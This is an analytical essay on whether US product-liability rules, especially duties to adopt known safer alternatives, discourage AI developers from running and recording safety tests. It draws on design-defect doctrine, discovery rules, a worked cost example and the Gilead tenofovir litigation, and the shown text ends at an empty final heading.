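# Do legal duties to adopt known safer alternatives discourage AI developers from recording safety experiments?

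## The claim and the law it rests on

Product liability law lets people injured by a product make the company that designed or sold it pay for the harm. Under much of this law in the United States, a jury decides whether a product was too dangerous partly by comparing it with a safer product the company could have sold instead. Some rules also leave a company worse off if it knew of the safer version and rejected it. The disincentive claim is critics' argument that such rules give developers of artificial intelligence (AI) a reason not to run, record or keep the tests that would reveal safer versions.

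Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) made an early, plain statement of the claim for AI in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. They warned that developers might avoid investigating or documenting risks for fear that the record would later help plaintiffs prove negligence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan concluded that any form of compensatory liability tends to have this effect. Ramakrishnan also thinks that market pressure accounts for much of the effect, since bad test results can hurt a company's reputation even without a lawsuit. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, expects nearly the opposite, that the threat of lawsuits pushes companies to keep testing and that litigation brings out facts about risk that regulators lack.

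### From the engineer's file to the courtroom

A hypothetical developer has a popular chatbot. Before a release, an engineer compares two versions that differ in one stage of training. The engineer runs both through 2,000 simulated conversations in which a user mentions suicide. The cautious version gives a dangerous reply in 20 of them and the less cautious version in 90. But in a two-week trial, real users spend 8 percent less time with the cautious version. The engineer writes a six-page report, saves it on a shared drive and links to it in the form for the launch review, where managers decide whether to release a product. The managers read the report, discuss it for half an hour and release the less cautious version. Eight months later, a user dies by suicide after weeks of conversation with the chatbot, and the family sues the developer.

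The family's lawyers ask for every document that compares the safety of the chatbot's versions, and the company has to hand over the six pages. The lawyers can use them to show that a safer design existed, because the company had built one, and that it was feasible, because it ran for two weeks with real users at a measured cost. They can use the link in the launch form to show that the managers, and so the company, knew the result. They can then argue that the company consciously disregarded the danger, which could lead to punitive damages, money awarded beyond compensation as punishment.

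That last step is the hardest. Under section 3294 of the California Civil Code, a plaintiff needs "clear and convincing evidence" of oppression, fraud or malice. The Judicial Council of California's *California Civil Jury Instructions (CACI)* (2017) explain that a person acts with knowing disregard when they are aware of the "probable dangerous consequences" of their conduct and deliberately fail to avoid them. A worse score in a simulation falls short of that standard, as the company would argue. Against a corporation, section 3294 also requires that an officer, director or managing agent had the culpable state of mind. The engineer's private knowledge would not be enough, so the launch form may damage the company more than the report.

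The company's lawyers can use the same six pages to show that somebody looked for the danger before release, measured it and reported it to the people who decided. The family can describe the 8 percent as revenue that the company was unwilling to lose to save a life. The company can answer that some of those users were lonely or grieving people who got less help because the cautious version cut them off. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company defended itself by citing "thorough testing" before release and a safety scorecard it had published. Ramakrishnan looked for a developer that had instead called its model's dangerous behaviour impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. Each one said it had taken reasonable precautions, a claim that a developer would struggle to support without test records.

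### Design defect and the safer alternative

A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one unit, such as a hairline crack in a bottle, while a design defect is in every unit because it lies in the plan. Courts therefore can't identify a design defect by comparing the product with a sound unit, and need another test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped off, and falling lumber hit him. His expert said that the loader should have had outriggers, arms that reach to the ground and steady the machine. The Supreme Court of California held that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the benefits of the design do not outweigh its dangers.

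The second standard is the risk-utility test. Under *Barker*, a jury may consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was mechanically feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and the consumer. The chatbot report has figures for nearly all of these factors.

Many US courts apply a more definite standard, the "reasonable alternative design", which means a feasible safer design whose omission makes the product legally defective. The wording comes from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential 1998 summary of the law by scholars and judges. CALI's teaching text *Design Defects (Socratic Script)* explains that the plaintiff must prove that such a design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury charge,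 the alternative must have been reasonable in the circumstances as well as possible.

Scholars disagree about how common this requirement is. In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the Restatement as its reporters, call it the majority position. Sharkey writes that courts have not widely adopted it, though most use some form of risk-utility test.

The difference determines which side is hurt when the company has no record. Where the plaintiff must prove that a safer alternative existed, the company's own comparison of designs would help the plaintiff, and a company that never made one has deprived the plaintiff of that evidence. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, *Barker* makes the manufacturer prove that the benefits outweighed the risks, on the ground that the technical facts are "peculiarly within the knowledge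 of the manufacturer". A manufacturer with no records has little evidence to meet that burden. Plaintiffs can also sometimes show an alternative without the company's records. In *Barker*, the defence's own expert conceded that a competitor offered outriggers as optional equipment on a taller loader.

It is less certain that a chatbot is a product at all. van der Merwe and colleagues reported in 2024 that courts had mostly held that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one. Sharkey argues that the scale of the possible harm is reason enough to treat chatbots as products, and the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI systems. If a court rules that a chatbot is not a product, the family can still sue for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care.

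### Known options and options a company should have found

A duty to adopt a known safer option differs from a duty to look for safer options. If the law imposed only the duty to adopt, ignorance would be a complete defence. The disincentive claim would then follow almost from logic alone, because a developer that never compared its two chatbots could not have knowingly rejected the safer one. A duty to look reduces the advantage of not knowing, because it makes the developer responsible for failing to make the comparison.

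Courts base the duty to investigate on two kinds of knowledge. Actual knowledge is what a company knew, which plaintiffs usually prove from its records and witnesses. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a company as knowing because reasonable care would have revealed it. California's jury instruction on negligent design, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2024), covers both. It tells jurors to weigh what the defendant "knew or should have known" about the harm against the burden of preventing it. The notes to the instruction cite a 1970 decision that a maker of dangerous goods is negligent if it omits reasonable tests that would have revealed the defect. *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on tracing fault in AI systems, cites a long-standing rule that holds manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert.

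So not testing gives a manufacturer little protection from liability. FindLaw's *Documenting A Manufacturer's Design Process* describes a suit against the machine maker Ingersoll-Rand in which a manager testified that the company had not tested any additional safety features because it was a "complete waste of time". The court concluded that the company had not done enough to minimise the risks. Product liability can also arise after a sale. Sharkey notes that the Restatement supports a duty to warn later buyers and users when the seller knows, or reasonably should know, of a substantial risk.

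Constructive knowledge still helps a plaintiff less than actual knowledge, so the disincentive claim keeps some force. Suppose nobody had compared the two chatbots. The family would need an expert to say that a careful developer would have made the comparison and what it would have shown. The expert would have to guess the result, and the defendant owns the model's training code. The notes to the California instruction quote a court's remark that failure to test "cannot, standing alone, cause any injury". The plaintiff has to show that the missing test would have led to a safer design, a better warning or no release. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that the opacity of AI models may make this hard to prove. Ramakrishnan replies that courts regularly relax the proof of causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that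 if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. A developer gains less by skipping the test the more readily judges apply this reasoning to AI.

Even then, a company that did no testing keeps one advantage. A jury can find that it should have known of a danger, but can much less easily find that it consciously disregarded one nobody there had seen. Rane (2026) argues more generally in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the people best placed to foresee what an AI system will do have the least incentive to find out. Rane would have courts decide responsibility by how diligently each party informed itself, so that wilful blindness would count against a party.

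Under strict liability, a company pays for harm even if it took every reasonable care, so what it knew would no longer decide whether it pays. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and a third colleague listed this among the possible remedies in 2024, but by 2026 Ramakrishnan thought it would solve only part of the problem at most. Proof of what the company knew would still raise punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. And because the company would pay for any harm its product causes, it would have a stronger reason to avoid evidence that the product can cause harm at all.

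### Discovery, privilege and the duty to preserve

The family obtains the six pages through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. In federal court, Rule 26 (*Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*) allows discovery of any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, even if it would not be admissible at trial. Proportionality depends partly on the parties' relative access to information, which favours a family facing an AI company. Handing over a document does not necessarily make it public, since a judge can order the parties to keep it confidential.

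Privilege is a legal right to withhold a communication or document. The best-known kind protects confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If the engineer had copied the company's lawyer on the report, it probably still wouldn't be privileged, because it would be an engineering document. Even if it were privileged, the family's lawyers could question the engineer under oath about the results.

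Work-product protection shields material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. The other side can still get these "trial preparation" materials by showing need, according to the official notes to the discovery rules in the U.S. Code (2011). Judges give more protection to a lawyer's own thoughts about the case. A comparison made to choose between two versions for release would not normally qualify, because the company would have made it with or without a lawsuit, but one that outside lawyers commissioned after the first complaint might qualify.

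The duty to preserve begins when a company should reasonably expect litigation. Until then, it may usually delete old files on a routine schedule, unless another law requires it to keep them. After that, it must stop. Under Rule 37(e) of the federal rules, a judge can order measures to repair the harm when a party loses electronic records through carelessness. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavorable to that party. A developer that shreds the six pages after the death is therefore in serious trouble. But these rules don't require anyone to create a record, so a developer whose engineer never wrote the pages hasn't broken them.

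### The records that AI developers make

AI developers routinely make comparisons of this kind. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a system and measure the effect. They might train the chatbot with and without a set of example conversations about self-harm, then count the dangerous replies from each version. The purpose is usually scientific or commercial, but a lawyer will see two designs with a safety score for each.

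An evaluation run puts a fixed set of prompts through a model and scores the replies. The software typically logs the model version, prompts, outputs and date, and a busy team may generate thousands of logs that no one rereads. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system behave harmfully and record the particular dangers they find. A red-team report can be strong proof that the company knew of a risk without proving that it had a fix. Launch review records show who saw the results, what they weighed and who approved the launch. Employees also discuss this work in chat messages and bug tickets, where they tend to write less carefully.

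AI tools log by default, so a developer who wants to test without leaving records has to switch the logging off or set the logs to expire. That probably takes more effort than leaving no records in a machine shop. The same incentive applies to records of use. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer can log what people do with a model it runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the model for anyone to download, victims of a cyberattack will find it hard to show that this model was involved. In that respect, the need to prove causation gives developers a reason to choose the riskier form of release.

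### Four behaviours

"Discouraging safety records" can mean several things, and the chatbot developer could respond to its lawyers' worries in any of these ways.

| Behaviour | In the chatbot example | What a plaintiff can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Not testing | Nobody compares the two versions | Testimony that nobody looked; experts' own tests |
| Testing without a record | The engineer reports the result aloud and lets the logs expire | Witnesses' memories; stray messages |
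| Recording under a lawyer's direction | Outside counsel commissions the comparison and receives the report | The underlying facts; the report itself if the protection fails |
| Recording without publishing | The six pages stay on the internal drive | The whole report, through discovery |

The harm to safety decreases steeply from the top row to the bottom. A company that does not test has no knowledge to act on. One that tests without keeping a record can fix today's model, but next year's engineers may have to rediscover what it learned. A report held by lawyers may never reach the people who could use it. An unpublished report is still fully available inside the company, but not to outsiders.

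Evidence for one behaviour is therefore weak evidence for another, and writers on AI liability often consider only one. *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026), a lawyer's article for compliance staff, advises companies to be cautious in how they talk about their commitment to AI best practices. This advice concerns public statements, and a company could follow it fully while doing more testing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that firms and their insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Its evidence comes from cyber insurance and concerns investigations after an incident, when a lawsuit is already expected, which is a different situation from that of an engineer choosing between two chatbots before launch.

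All four rows of the table may look the same to an outside observer. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) complain in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI labs are not open enough about their safety measures and testing procedures, but that lack of openness would be visible in every row. Court files overrepresent companies that wrote things down, because plaintiffs could find their documents, while a test that nobody ran leaves no records to hand over.

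## When ignorance pays: a worked example

How much a developer gains by not knowing about a safer option depends on how the law treats a developer that never looked for one. Economists analyse the choice of whether to look by comparing expected costs. The expected cost of a harm is its cost multiplied by its probability, so a 4 percent chance of a $100 million harm has an expected cost of $4 million.

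*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the standard theory. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Under strict liability, a company pays for both its precautions and the harm, so it chooses the precautions that minimize the total. Under negligence, it pays for the harm only if its care falls below the court's standard. If the court sets that standard correctly, the company will meet it. In this simple case, either rule produces the right amount of care.

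The result for negligence doesn't hold when a court can't observe a precaution, because the court can't include it in the standard and a company can skip it without being negligent. Strict liability still gives the company a reason to take the precaution, because the company pays for the harm whether or not it was negligent. A test before release can be hard for a court to observe, especially if nobody recorded it.

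Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, examined the earlier decision whether to learn about a danger at all. As Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) summarise the results in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn. Negligence gives them too little incentive if courts judge a company only by what it actually knew, and too much if courts demand the care that a fully informed company would have taken, however expensive the information was.

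### One test under four rules

Suppose a developer is about to release a product that has a 4 percent chance of causing $100 million of harm. It can run a $0.2 million test that has a 50 percent chance of finding a safer alternative. The alternative would cost $1 million and cut the chance of harm to 1 percent. If the test doesn't find a safer alternative, none exists.

Without the test, the expected harm is $4 million. With it, the developer has an even chance of finding and adopting the alternative. If that happens, the total cost, including expected harm, falls to $2 million, with $1 million spent on the alternative and $1 million of expected harm remaining. Otherwise the total stays at $4 million. The average is $3 million, or $3.2 million including the price of the test, so the test is worth $0.8 million to society.

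Now suppose the developer is liable only if it actually knew of the alternative and rejected it. If it doesn't test, it owes nothing. A test costs $0.2 million and has a 50 percent chance of revealing an alternative, which the developer would then buy for $1 million rather than face $4 million of expected liability. Testing therefore costs it $0.7 million on average, so it chooses not to test.

Most of that $0.7 million is the expected price of the alternative. The developer avoids the test because, if the test showed the alternative to be safer, the developer would obey the duty to adopt it. Tripling the penalty for knowing rejection would not change the developer's decision, since it would never reject an alternative this cheap.

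The comparison changes if a court can treat a developer that didn't test as knowing what the test would have shown, which is called constructive knowledge. Let s be the probability that a court does this when a safer alternative existed and harm occurred, and assume for simplicity that it then awards the whole $100 million. An alternative exists half the time, so not testing has an expected cost of $2 million × s. Testing still costs $0.7 million, so it is cheaper when s exceeds 0.35.

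| Rule | Developer's cost if it does not test | Developer's cost if it tests | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for actual knowledge only | $0 | $0.7 million | No |
| Constructive knowledge, with probability s | $2 million × s | $0.7 million | If s exceeds 0.35 |
| Failure to test is itself negligent | $4 million | $0.7 million | Yes |
| Strict liability | $4 million | $3.2 million | Yes |

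Under what Shavell calls "complete" negligence, the duty of care includes a duty to become informed, so a developer that skips the test pays for any harm that follows. This gives the developer a very strong reason to test, but the developer also pays when the test would have found nothing. That is hard to reconcile with the courts' view that a missing test does not by itself cause an injury.

Constructive knowledge can also produce too much testing. Suppose s is 1 and the test costs $1.2 million. The test isn't worth running, because finding out is worth only $1 million to society. But the developer would pay $1.7 million on average if it tested and $2 million if it did not, so it tests. Courts can avoid this waste by holding a developer only to what a worthwhile test would have revealed. The phrase "reasonable care" in the definition of constructive knowledge allows this, provided that judges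 and juries don't use hindsight to decide which tests were worthwhile.

For AI, s may well be low. Rane points out that the only way to discover what a model has learned is to study its behaviour, and that the makers of closed models have the computing resources and access to do this, while an injured family has neither. Rane would give these developers an affirmative duty to investigate their models' behaviour thoroughly and document their efforts to correct harmful tendencies. Courts would also presume that AI should not make decisions that could well harm people. A developer could rebut this presumption by publishing its analyses or by showing that independent testers had tried the model on a representative range of real uses.

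In the example, Rane's proposal makes ignorance more expensive for developers and gives those that test a defence. The European Union's new product liability rules similarly presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. Rane compares the approach to *res ipsa loquitur*, an old negligence doctrine under which a defendant that controlled the thing that caused an injury may have to explain what happened. However, Rane bases the case for reform on developers' incentives, not on a measurement of how much testing they skip.

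### Harms that only the company can prove

Strict liability gives the developer in the example a financial reason to test, because testing saves it $0.8 million. But victims still have to prove that the product hurt them. Wagner (1997) objected in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that Shavell's result assumes they can do so without the company's help.

Wagner studied chemicals that may cause cancer or other disease decades after exposure. Courts require the victim to produce research showing that the chemical can cause such an illness. Some of that research is missing because scientists can't ethically feed suspected poisons to people, but much of it is missing only because nobody paid for the studies. Courts make the victim bear both kinds of uncertainty, a result Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance", although the manufacturer knows what is in the product and can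 change the design most cheaply before sale.

Now suppose that victims of an untested product can prove causation in only half of cases, and that the test would let them prove it in every case. Under strict liability, not testing then costs the developer $2 million, while testing still costs $3.2 million. The developer will test only if victims could prove causation without the test in more than 80 percent of cases.

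Wagner also describes a "penalty for knowledge". Some courts excuse a manufacturer that did "state-of-the-art" research and still missed a danger, but a manufacturer can't rely on this defence. Plaintiffs typically choose where to sue, and some states don't recognise the defence. Where it is available, a jury may still decide that the research fell slightly short of the standard. The manufacturer then loses the defence, and the plaintiff can use any adverse results against it.

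As evidence, Wagner cites the lack of any toxicity research on more than 80 percent of chemicals in commerce. Liability may have discouraged testing, but the gap could also exist because tests were expensive and neither customers nor regulators demanded them. Wagner also blames markets and regulators, and holds the liability rules responsible only "in part". The figure shows that widespread ignorance can persist under American tort law, but not how much of it the law causes.

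Wagner acknowledges that the argument also applies less well to harms that appear quickly or leave a distinctive trace. A death after weeks of saved conversations with a chatbot is easier to connect to the product than a cancer that appears 20 years after exposure to a solvent. The AI harms most like those Wagner describes would be diffuse, such as a small rise in depression among millions of users, which people without the developer's data might be unable to detect. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) proposes that liability rules should make companies disclose what they know about widespread harms and rigorously investigate what they have chosen not to know.

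### What a record costs and what it is worth

Wagner (2004) argued in *Commons Ignorance* that when the stakes are high, companies resist producing incriminating information and pay to discredit public research that suggests they are doing harm. Wagner also expects them to resist documenting their products' bad effects.

Suppose the developer has run the test and found an alternative that costs $5 million instead of $1 million. It would prevent only $3 million of expected harm, so the developer is right to reject it. An engineer writes up the comparison. If the product later causes harm, a jury may misread the document as proof that the developer knowingly put money before safety. Say there is a 10 percent chance that the jury does this and triples the damages, from $100 million to $300 million. With a 4 percent chance of harm, the record adds 4 percent × 10 percent × $200 million, or $0.8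 million, to the developer's expected costs.

This assumes the developer would owe the first $100 million anyway, as under strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that was right to reject the alternative should owe nothing. A misreading would then cost it the full $300 million, and the record would add $1.2 million.

The record may not be worth $0.8 million to the engineers. It is worth $0.2 million if it only saves the next team from repeating the test, but much more if the alternative later becomes cheaper. Suppose the alternative's price might fall to $1 million before the next release, and that nobody would think to look again without the record. Under strict liability, adopting the cheaper alternative would save the developer $2 million, so a 40 percent chance of the price drop would cover the whole cost of the record. Under a rule that punishes only actual knowledge, the developer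 would get no such saving, and the record would only oblige it to buy an alternative it could otherwise have forgotten.

The record may also help in court. Under negligence, a developer with no record might be unable to show that it had weighed its options, and so lose a case it deserved to win. If the chance of this is above 30 percent, the expected loss exceeds $1.2 million and the record pays for itself as a defence. A chance that high is more plausible in California, where the manufacturer bears the burden of proof, than in states where the plaintiff does.

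All these comparisons depend heavily on the 10 percent chance of a misreading. If the chance were 2 percent, the record would add only $0.16 million under strict liability, less than the cost of repeating the test. The high standard of proof for punitive damages should keep the chance low, but experiments on jurors who read written trade-offs between safety and money give some reason to fear that it is higher.

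A developer that adopts the alternative has much less to fear from the record, which shows it did what the law required. The main exception is a claim about units it sold before adding the improvement. The law therefore discourages developers mostly from recording tests of options they reject. If courts never made mistakes, it would discourage them only from recording tests of options they were wrong to reject, and the law intends developers to be liable for those rejections.

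Even then, the developer might try to avoid liability by keeping no record. Suppose it tests the original $1 million alternative, writes nothing down and rejects it. Its expected liability is $4 million multiplied by the chance that plaintiffs can prove what it knew. When that chance is below 25 percent, rejecting the alternative costs less than adopting it, so testing without a record can leave the product no safer even though the developer knows the results.

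If courts can make mistakes, a developer may also face the cost after sensibly rejecting an alternative. Under strict liability, the extra $0.8 million would make the developer willing to spend up to $3.8 million on an alternative that prevents $3 million of harm. Court error may also discourage testing when software logs every test. Suppose a test has a 25 percent chance of finding a $1 million alternative, a 25 percent chance of finding a $5 million one, and a 50 percent chance of finding nothing. With perfect courts, the test is worth $0.3 million to the developer. A 10 percent chance that a court misreads a sensible rejection reduces that value to $0.1 million, and a 15 percent chance reduces it to zero.

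### What the arithmetic leaves out

The developer in the example considers only liability and engineering costs. A real developer also loses customers when its product hurts people. If it expected to lose more than about $47 million of business after a harm, it would run the original test even under a rule that punished only actual knowledge. But a developer's concern for its reputation can also discourage testing, as Ramakrishnan pointed out.

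The same figure applies to a developer that can't pay for all the harm it causes. Under strict liability, a start-up with less than about $47 million to lose would not run the test, because bankruptcy would spare it from paying the rest of the damages. Even a large company might be in this position if its AI system could cause billions of dollars of harm.

Insurance can weaken the incentive further. If an insurer charges the same premium whether or not the developer tests, the developer pays for the test and gets nothing back. Bajtelsmit and Thistle found a subtler problem that arises even when premiums depend on the precautions a company takes. A cautious company that doesn't investigate its risk can insure at an average price, while one that does may learn that its risk is unusually expensive. Fear of that discovery can outweigh the savings from better precautions, even under strict liability.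 The problem is probably small for a large developer, which can absorb a few million dollars. Bajtelsmit and Thistle also show that an insurer could remove the problem by charging everyone the same premium and giving a rebate to those who discover a serious danger and take the extra care it calls for.

Information may also save money. Suppose an untested developer already pays $1.5 million for a safeguard that the law requires of any developer with the same uncertainty. If a test that found no better alternative also showed that the safeguard was unnecessary, the developer would save $0.75 million on average, slightly more than the $0.7 million that testing costs it. Testing would then leave the developer better off, even under the actual-knowledge rule.

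Engineers change jobs, complain in chat messages and sometimes go to journalists or regulators, which raises the chance that plaintiffs can prove what the company knew. An instruction not to run a test can also leak, and a jury may judge it more harshly than a bad test result.

A company may also need the results for its own work. Alexander, Smith and Ivanek (2023), in *Safer not to know?*, describe a camera system that finds weeds or ripe fruit on a farm but could also reveal faecal contamination. The farm has to weigh the gain in productivity against the cost of dealing with any dangers the system reveals. The researchers' interviews suggest that lawyers may sometimes advise food companies against adopting such tools. But only a few of the 66 participants raised the problem, and Alexander and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how much it matters.

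AI developers need to compare versions to build their products, and a test with more than $0.7 million of commercial value would be worth running under any of the four rules. Such a test helps safety only if it also measures danger. The chatbot developer had a business reason to run the two-week trial, which measured how long people used each version, but it could have kept that trial and dropped the 2,000 simulated conversations about suicide.

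## The Gilead HIV drug cases: a duty to sell a known safer drug

In January 2024, a California appeals court held that a drug company could be liable for delaying a new drug that it knew was safer than the one it was selling. The duty applied only if the company actually knew the new drug was safer, so it resembled the rule in the worked example under which a developer does best by not testing. On August 3, 2026, the California Supreme Court rejected the duty, partly because the majority feared that drug companies would respond by not testing.

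### Two forms of one drug

Tenofovir is a potent drug against HIV, but it doesn't work when swallowed and can quickly damage the kidneys when injected. Gilead Sciences, which obtained exclusive rights to it in 1991, developed two forms that patients could take by mouth. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first, tenofovir disoproxil fumarate (TDF), in October 2001. TDF worked well against HIV but could harm the kidneys and bones. The second, tenofovir alafenamide fumarate (TAF), seemed to work at a lower dose, which might reduce that harm.

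As Groban recounted in the Supreme Court's majority opinion, *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), Gilead applied to test TAF in people one month after the FDA approved TDF. In the 14-day trial, 20 subjects took TAF and 10 took TDF. In 2004, Gilead announced that it had stopped developing TAF because the drug did not seem different enough from TDF. It resumed work in 2010, ran its first large trial in 2013 and won FDA approval in November 2015, two years before its TDF patent expired.

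About 24,000 people who had taken TDF sued, many of them for kidney, bone or tooth injuries. They alleged that Gilead knew by 2004 that TAF was safer and shelved it because it would take sales from TDF. They said the delay would let Gilead profit from TDF for most of its patent's life and then move patients to a newer drug with later patents. Gilead denied this in its *Court of Appeal Supplemental Response Brief*, arguing that it stopped developing TAF before it could have known the drug was safer, and that it acted on patients' needs and not for money. Gilead also told the Supreme Court that it had expected a clearly better TAF to attract new patients and earn an extra $1 billion between 2008 and 2013. No jury ever decided which account was true.

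The plaintiffs took much of their case from Gilead's own files. Their complaint quoted what appears to be a Gilead document describing the trial's goal as a more potent tenofovir with fewer side effects. Justice Evans, dissenting, cited an internal estimate that finishing TAF's development would cost $82 million, at a time when Gilead had more than $700 million in cash and marketable securities.

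The plaintiffs had dropped every claim that required them to prove TDF defective. They told the appeals court that they were not admitting TDF was free of defects, and that they feared federal drug law would override such a claim, but the Supreme Court treated the move as a concession. TDF is still on sale, and the plaintiffs accepted that some doctors and patients prefer it. They complained only that Gilead had denied them the choice for about nine years.

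### A duty that depended on knowledge

Section 1714 of the California Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Gilead argued that a manufacturer meets this duty by selling products without defects. The California Court of Appeal rejected that argument in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2024). It relied mainly on *Mexicali Rose v. Superior Court* (1992), in which a chicken bone in an enchilada injured a diner. Bones are natural to chicken, so the enchilada was not defective, but the diner could still sue the restaurant for preparing it carelessly.

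Gilead called the plaintiffs' theory a "duty to innovate", and others adopted the name. The Court of Appeal thought it misleading, because the plaintiffs did not claim that Gilead had to invent anything. The court applied the duty only to a company that had already invented an alternative and knew it was safer than its current drug and at least as effective. That company had to use reasonable care towards users of the current drug when deciding whether and when to release the alternative. It could still wait if it had a good reason.

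The judges left open whether a plaintiff could rely on constructive knowledge, meaning what Gilead should have known. They said such a claim would need a separate analysis, partly because it would expose companies to more hindsight from juries. Limiting the duty to actual knowledge therefore protected companies from unfair verdicts, but it also gave them more reason not to find out whether a new drug was safer. Suppose a company thinks an early trial of an improved drug has a 30 percent chance of a promising result. If a jury might conclude from that result that the company knew the drug was safer, the company would have to finish developing it or be ready to defend its refusal. If development costs $100 million, roughly what Gilead expected to spend on TAF, the duty adds as much as $30 million to the expected cost of a small trial, less whatever the new drug would earn.

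Gilead made this objection in general terms, warning that fear of lawsuits would discourage companies from starting work on improved drugs. The Court of Appeal answered that California courts had repeatedly refused to accept such warnings without evidence, and that Gilead had offered none. It also saw a tension between this warning and Gilead's claim that any company with a much better drug already had an "economic imperative" to sell it quickly. If so, the judges reasoned, a duty to do the same would hardly change the company's behaviour. This reply works less well for a drug that would mostly replace the company's own sales, as the plaintiffs argued TAF would, than for one the company is eager to sell.

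### Why the Supreme Court reversed

Under *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), California judges can exempt a category of conduct from the general duty of care after weighing seven factors, such as how foreseeable the harm was and how much the duty would burden society. Groban, writing for five of the seven justices, doubted that a manufacturer owes any duty beyond avoiding defects. But the majority assumed for the sake of argument that it might, and then exempted drug companies' decisions about alternative drugs. Only the certainty that the plaintiffs had suffered an injury weighed in their favour.

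The majority first reasoned that a company in Gilead's position in 2004 could not have had the knowledge the duty depended on. Early trials are small and short. With 20 people taking TAF, a side effect that affects one patient in a hundred had an 18 percent chance of appearing at all, and 14 days is too short to reveal damage that builds up over years. Companies usually learn about such effects in phase III trials, which enrol hundreds or thousands of patients for one to four years. Fewer than one in eight drugs that enter human trials win FDA approval.

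Groban also thought the connection between the delay and the injuries was too remote. An earlier start on TAF would have helped a particular patient only if the drug had succeeded in phase III, the FDA had approved it, and the patient's doctor had preferred it to TDF. Gilead controlled none of these steps. The duty would also require a company with a promising early result to pay for years of further trials that might fail.

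The finding about knowledge also decided much of the rest of the case. The majority accepted that a company would be to blame for delaying a safer drug purely for profit, but only if it could reliably know that the drug was safer.

Evans objected that the majority had decided a question of fact that belonged to a jury. The FDA judges a drug on data that the manufacturer supplies, so it is unclear how the manufacturer could learn anything about the drug's safety from the agency's approval. Evans also pointed out that the exemption seems to cover a company that has finished phase III, when even the majority thinks knowledge is possible. The holding is broader than the reasons for it. The law firm Gibson Dunn observes in *California Supreme Court Rejects a "Duty to Innovate" for Drug Manufacturers* that the reasoning depends heavily on TAF being unapproved and untested at scale. Lawyers at King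 & Spalding likewise caution in Law360's *How Calif. Ruling Defines Drug Cos.' R&D Responsibilities* that companies did not win blanket immunity for early development decisions.

For these plaintiffs, however, the case was over. Orrick's *Gilead Sciences Secures Landmark California Supreme Court Victory* (2026), an announcement by Gilead's law firm, reports that the victory eliminated nearly 23,000 cases.

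### The disincentive argument

The majority also adopted a version of the disincentive claim. Drug companies commonly study backup drugs alongside their leading candidate, because any one candidate will probably fail. Groban reasoned that if early data on a backup could later support a negligence suit, companies might stop studying backups, and patients would then wait longer for treatment whenever a leading candidate failed. Or a company might hold back a good drug until it had fully tested every backup, since it could be liable only after it began selling a drug.

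Groban also predicted that companies would spend too much on small improvements. A company could be sued for neglecting a safer version of an existing drug but not for neglecting a cure for an untreated disease, so it would have a legal reason to favour the safer version even when the cure would do more good.

These predictions could both be right at different stages, even though companies would study too few alternatives under one and develop too many under the other. The duty gives a company a reason not to test an untested alternative, as in the worked example. But once the company has a promising result, the duty gives it a reason to continue, even if it would rather spend the money elsewhere.

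Writing for the majority, Groban warned that if every manufacturer owed this duty, people could sue a carmaker for not offering automatic emergency braking sooner, even if its cars were not defective. He added that manufacturers might avoid testing safety improvements "altogether", for fear that someone would use the preliminary findings against them. The court expressly left other industries undecided, so this warning is not a ruling. Still, the law firm Faegre Drinker expects the decision to have substantial implications for product liability (*California Supreme Court Rejects Duty to Innovate*, 2026).

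Nearly all of this concerns tests that companies would not run. The majority did not suggest that drug companies would run tests without recording them. That would hardly be possible for human trials, because a company needs the FDA's permission to begin and can't win approval without recorded results. The one prediction about records implied that companies would keep them. The International Association of Defense Counsel, a lawyers' group, warned that manufacturers would search their development histories for every alternative they might be blamed for not selling.

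The plaintiffs also accused Gilead of fraudulently concealing what it knew about TAF, so the litigation did touch on recording results without publishing them. In 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed the negligence claim but rejected the concealment claim, finding that Gilead had no duty to tell TDF users about TAF. Federal law also forbids companies from promoting an unapproved drug as safe or effective. Drug companies therefore have legal reasons, unrelated to hiding evidence, for keeping early results private, and most AI developers do not have these reasons.

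### Predictions without measurements

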